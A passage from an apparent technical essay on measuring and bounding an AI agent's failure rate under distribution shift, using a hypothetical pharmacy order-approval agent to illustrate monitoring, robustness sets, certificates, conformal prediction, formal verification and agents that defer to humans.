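A small shift can do serious damage before the pharmacy detects it. Suppose one order in 500 starts to come from a new source, and all of these orders are for patients who have had cancer, a group that used to make up 5% of orders. The group's share rises to 5.19%. Over a day of 10,000 orders, chance alone typically moves the share by 0.22 percentage points, so one day's orders can't reliably reveal the rise. The rise takes about 12 days to reach three standard errors. If the agent wrongly approves every order from the new source, it will have made about 240 dangerous approvals by then.

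Watching more features also produces more false alarms. A monitor that tracks a thousand independent features and raises an alarm at three standard errors will average more than one false alarm per check. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real shifts.

The monitor would work very well if it tracked the right combination. Mistaken daily methotrexate orders for arthritis patients with past cancer normally arrive once in a hundred days, so two in one morning would be alarming. But a developer who knew to count those orders could block them instead.

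### Narrowing the allowed shifts

A worst case over every shift within a radius includes many shifts that could never happen. One alternative is to specify which parts of the distribution can change. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, divide the variables into three kinds: those whose distribution must stay fixed, those whose distribution may change, and the rest, which depend on the others as before. Their method then finds the subgroup of a chosen size with the highest average loss. It selects the subgroup using only the first two kinds of variable, and keeps the distribution of the fixed variables the same as in the full data.

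They tried this on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors at one hospital ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients, while doctors at another ordered it for 23% of a similar population. The researchers held demographics and disease fixed and let how often doctors ordered tests vary. In a sample of 10,000 patients from the first hospital, the 39% subgroup on which the model did worst had a testing rate of 23%. The model's estimated accuracy on that subgroup was close to its real accuracy at the second hospital.

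This result is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of hospitals, and the researchers already knew how the two hospitals differed. The method also can't evaluate situations missing from the data, such as intensive care when all the patients came from an emergency department. Evaluating very small subgroups takes a lot of data. The models used to estimate losses may also smooth over rare regions where the loss is high, as Subbaswamy and colleagues warn, and the pharmacy's failure region is one of these.

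Choosing the subgroup's size is another way of choosing a radius. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, give a simple example in which the worst 20% subgroup implies that doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. They instead describe a shift by changing a named mechanism. For a doctor's decision to order a test, this could be

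new log-odds of ordering = old log-odds + δ

with a limit on the size of δ. Different patients can have different values of δ, and several mechanisms can change at once. People who know the hospital can judge whether a given δ is realistic, which is hard to do with a KL radius.

For the pharmacy, the mechanism might be a clinic's choice between "daily" and "weekly" on methotrexate orders. If 1% of these orders say "daily", raising the log-odds of "daily" by 2 increases that share to 6.9%. Changing the log-odds of one yes-or-no choice by at most δ can't raise any density ratio above e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. Three million orders without a failure support a bound of one failure in a million before the change, and so a bound of 7.4 in a million after it. If the software also drops the dates from patients' diagnoses, the bound no longer applies, because the promise covers only the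 change in the clinic's choice.

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, turn the question round. They fix an unacceptable level of risk and look for the smallest shift that reaches it, so nobody has to choose a radius in advance. Their measure of size charges for moving inputs and for reweighting them:

cost of shift = θ₁ × average squared movement + θ₂ × divergence of the weights

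A very large θ₁ rules out movement, and a very large θ₂ rules out reweighting. If p is one in a million and the limit is one in 10,000, the smallest reweighting that reaches the limit has a KL divergence of 0.00036 nats. For the agent that ignores decimal points, adding 0.001 kilograms to the weight on one order in 10,000 is enough to reach it, if those orders contain overdoses. The developers still have to choose θ₁ and θ₂, and so decide how many kilograms are equivalent to a nat. The method also returns the shift it finds, which experts can examine, but the developers have to judge whether that shift could really happen.

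### Why a clean test can look perfectly robust

Thams and colleagues can estimate the loss after a shift by reweighting the test data:

estimated loss under Q = (1/n) × sum of density ratio × observed loss

If the test contains no failures, every observed loss is zero, so the estimate and its usual standard error are zero for any choice of density ratios. A test with no failures would therefore seem to prove that no shift could do harm, as it would with Lam's approximation for small radii. Thams and colleagues' own approximation for small shifts, which avoids reweighting, has the same weakness.

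If an agent never fails on a test set, even the worst subgroup of that set has zero loss. In Blanchet and colleagues' method, no reweighting of such a test set can reach the risk limit, so the agent looks infinitely stable unless the method also changes the inputs. The method must then find the nearest failure to each input, which is difficult when the agent is a neural network.

A tester can avoid this mistake by bounding p before applying the shift. If no density ratio exceeds M, then q is at most M × 3/n with 95% confidence. For 10,000 clean orders and an M of 7.4, the bound is about 0.0022. The test therefore supports a limit of about 22 dangerous approvals a day, not zero.

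### Certificates for black-box models

A black-box certificate bounds a model's loss under shift using only its performance on test data, without inspecting how it works. Weber and colleagues construct one from the Hellinger distance, H, which runs from 0 to 1:

H² = ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

For failure rates, their bound is equivalent to

q ≤ (√p × (1 − H²) + √(1 − p) × √(H²(2 − H²)))²

as long as H² is at most 1 − √p. The only assumptions are that the loss is bounded and that Q is within the stated distance of P. Certificates based on Wasserstein distance usually also require a smooth model, and in a synthetic comparison they became looser as the network grew, whereas this one did not.

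Weber and colleagues calculated certificates for large image and language models, including one trained on ImageNet. In another experiment, they trained a network to sort handwritten digits into two groups that had different colours, and it failed when they swapped the colours. Replacing 1% of the training distribution with colour-swapped digits shifts it by a Hellinger distance of 0.07. For a network that makes no errors on the original colours, the certificate allows an error rate of up to 1%, which is the rate it would have if it got every swapped digit wrong.

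The bound is less useful for rare failures. If p is one in a million and H is 0.01, q could still be as high as 0.00023, and lowering p almost to zero only reduces that limit to 0.0002. The published version for finite samples also uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages that doesn't account for failures being rare. After three million clean orders, Hoeffding's inequality shows only that p is below about 0.0007. Someone certifying the pharmacy's agent should put the rule-of-three bound into the formula instead.

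### Conformal prediction under shift

Conformal prediction lets a model give a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose the agent can either approve an order or refer it, and scores how badly each decision fits the order. It lists every decision that scores below a threshold, and a pharmacist takes over unless the list contains only "approve".

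To set the threshold, the pharmacy calculates the score of the right decision on each of 999 orders where that decision is known. If a new order comes from the same distribution, the score of its right decision is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. Setting the threshold at the tenth highest of the 999 scores therefore leaves out the right decision at most 1% of the time, however good or bad the agent is. This limit applies to the average over all orders, so every one of those errors could involve methotrexate.

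A reliability guarantee also depends on the distribution staying the same. Cauchois and colleagues built 95% prediction intervals for nine datasets and then reweighted the test data along the direction in which the inputs varied most. Even small shifts often made the intervals miss more than 5% of the true values, sometimes far more.

The usual correction is to choose a stricter threshold. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a shift of ρ in total variation lowers the promised success rate by at most ρ, so to promise 99% under a shift of 0.005, the pharmacy should aim for 99.5% without a shift. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies this kind of correction to planning safe actions in changing environments. For other f-divergences, Cauchois and colleagues calculate the correction with the same two-outcome equation that gives the worst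 failure rate. Promising 99% under a KL shift of 0.01 nats means aiming for about 99.84%, which requires at least about 630 orders.

Conformal prediction can thus provide ordinary guarantees with little data, but the earlier problem returns for rare failures. A 99.99% guarantee under the same KL shift would require more than 10⁴⁷ orders. With fewer, the threshold becomes infinite, so the agent lists both decisions for every order and the pharmacists have to make every decision themselves. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) notes that its guarantee holds only for certain combinations of data amount, failure probability and shift size. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) likewise gives a condition for the threshold to be finite and therefore useful.

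Some methods also handle moved inputs. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow small changes to most inputs and arbitrary changes to a small share of them. Their method adds a margin to the threshold to cover the small changes and uses a stricter quantile to cover the arbitrary ones. The margin depends on how much the agent's scores change, so the pharmacy's faulty scale would require a large margin even though its error is tiny.

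Other work tries to avoid the drawbacks of preparing for every shift. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats changes in the inputs separately from changes in how the right answer depends on them. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers all shifts whose density ratios are bounded and belong to a class chosen in advance. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) reports prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. Its method reduced the gap between promised and actual success rates to 3.2%. That is good for many uses, but it is 32,000 times the pharmacy's original failure rate.

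### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification, which Christiano hoped to combine with adversarial training, doesn't need a distribution. If a proof shows that a model obeys a written rule on every input in a given set, the probability of a violation is zero under any Q confined to that set, even if an opponent chooses the inputs.

*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called interval bound propagation. It starts with a range for each input and calculates the range of values each layer of the network could produce. Suppose one unit computes 3a − 2b, where a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output must lie between 1.5 and 2.5. If the agent approves an order only when this output is below 1, it can't approve any order with a and b in those ranges.

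Such a method can fail to prove a true property. If two units output the same number x, between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but a calculation that uses only their ranges can show only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. Kohli and colleagues therefore call their more precise approach sound but incomplete, meaning that its proofs are reliable but it may fail to prove some true properties. In 2019 they also said that verification methods did not easily scale to modern neural networks.

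The pharmacy could try to prove that its agent refers every order above a certain dose per kilogram, for all weights from 2 to 300 kilograms. Including the software that reads weights in the proof would expose the agent that ignores decimal points. A proof about the network alone could miss it, because the network would receive 70.001 kilograms as 70,001, which is outside the range the proof covers.

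### Agents that stop or ask for help

An agent could also limit the damage from a shift by recognising unfamiliar situations and handing them to someone else. If a detector referred 90% of the arthritis clinic's dangerous orders to a pharmacist, the agent would make one dangerous approval a day instead of ten. The pharmacy could check this rate with as few as 30 independent failures. If the detector catches all 30, then by the rule of three, the pharmacy can be 95% confident that it misses at most about 10%. But the 30 failures have to be representative of those under Q, so the pharmacy needs to know something about the failures it is trying to catch.

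Detectors of unfamiliar situations can be unreliable. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes experiments with CoinRun agents that had learned to run to the right-hand wall instead of the coin. An agent could ask for help at any step, after which a mentor played the rest of the level. Several established detection methods did no better than asking at random. The best methods were simple, such as asking when the agent's most likely action had a low probability, or with a fixed probability at every step. Plaut notes that the fixed-probability method succeeds only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. The longer an agent goes without finishing, the more likely it is to have asked for help, but that help would come too late if its mistake were a poisoning.

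Language models may be better at recognising risk. Across 15 models and five sets of multiple-choice questions, Plaut and colleagues found that a model's answer was more likely to be correct when the model gave it a higher probability. But in models trained for chat, the probability was a poor estimate of how often the model was right, so the pharmacy couldn't treat 99% confidence as a 1% failure rate.

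In another experiment, researchers told 12 language models that they could abandon a task and when they should. On 144 simulated tool-use tasks, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. Another language model assigned the scores, and the researchers didn't test whether a general instruction to be careful would have worked as well. An average improvement also reveals little about the rarest failures.

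Plaut and colleagues have proved stronger results under idealised assumptions. One theorem shows that an agent whose mistakes may be impossible to repair can perform almost as well as its mentor while the rate at which it asks for help falls towards zero. The theorem assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones and that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones. It also makes standard assumptions about how hard the mentor's behaviour is to learn.

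Another theorem covers an agent that has no mentor but can take a safe action, such as doing nothing, when it is unsure. The theorem assumes that situations arrive independently from one distribution and that the reward for acting changes gradually as situations become less familiar. The agent can then explore cautiously outwards from what it knows. The faulty scale breaks the second assumption, because a change of 0.001 kilograms turns a correct refusal into a dangerous approval. An agent that judged familiarity by weight would find a patient of 70.001 kilograms almost entirely familiar and would have no reason to ask for help.
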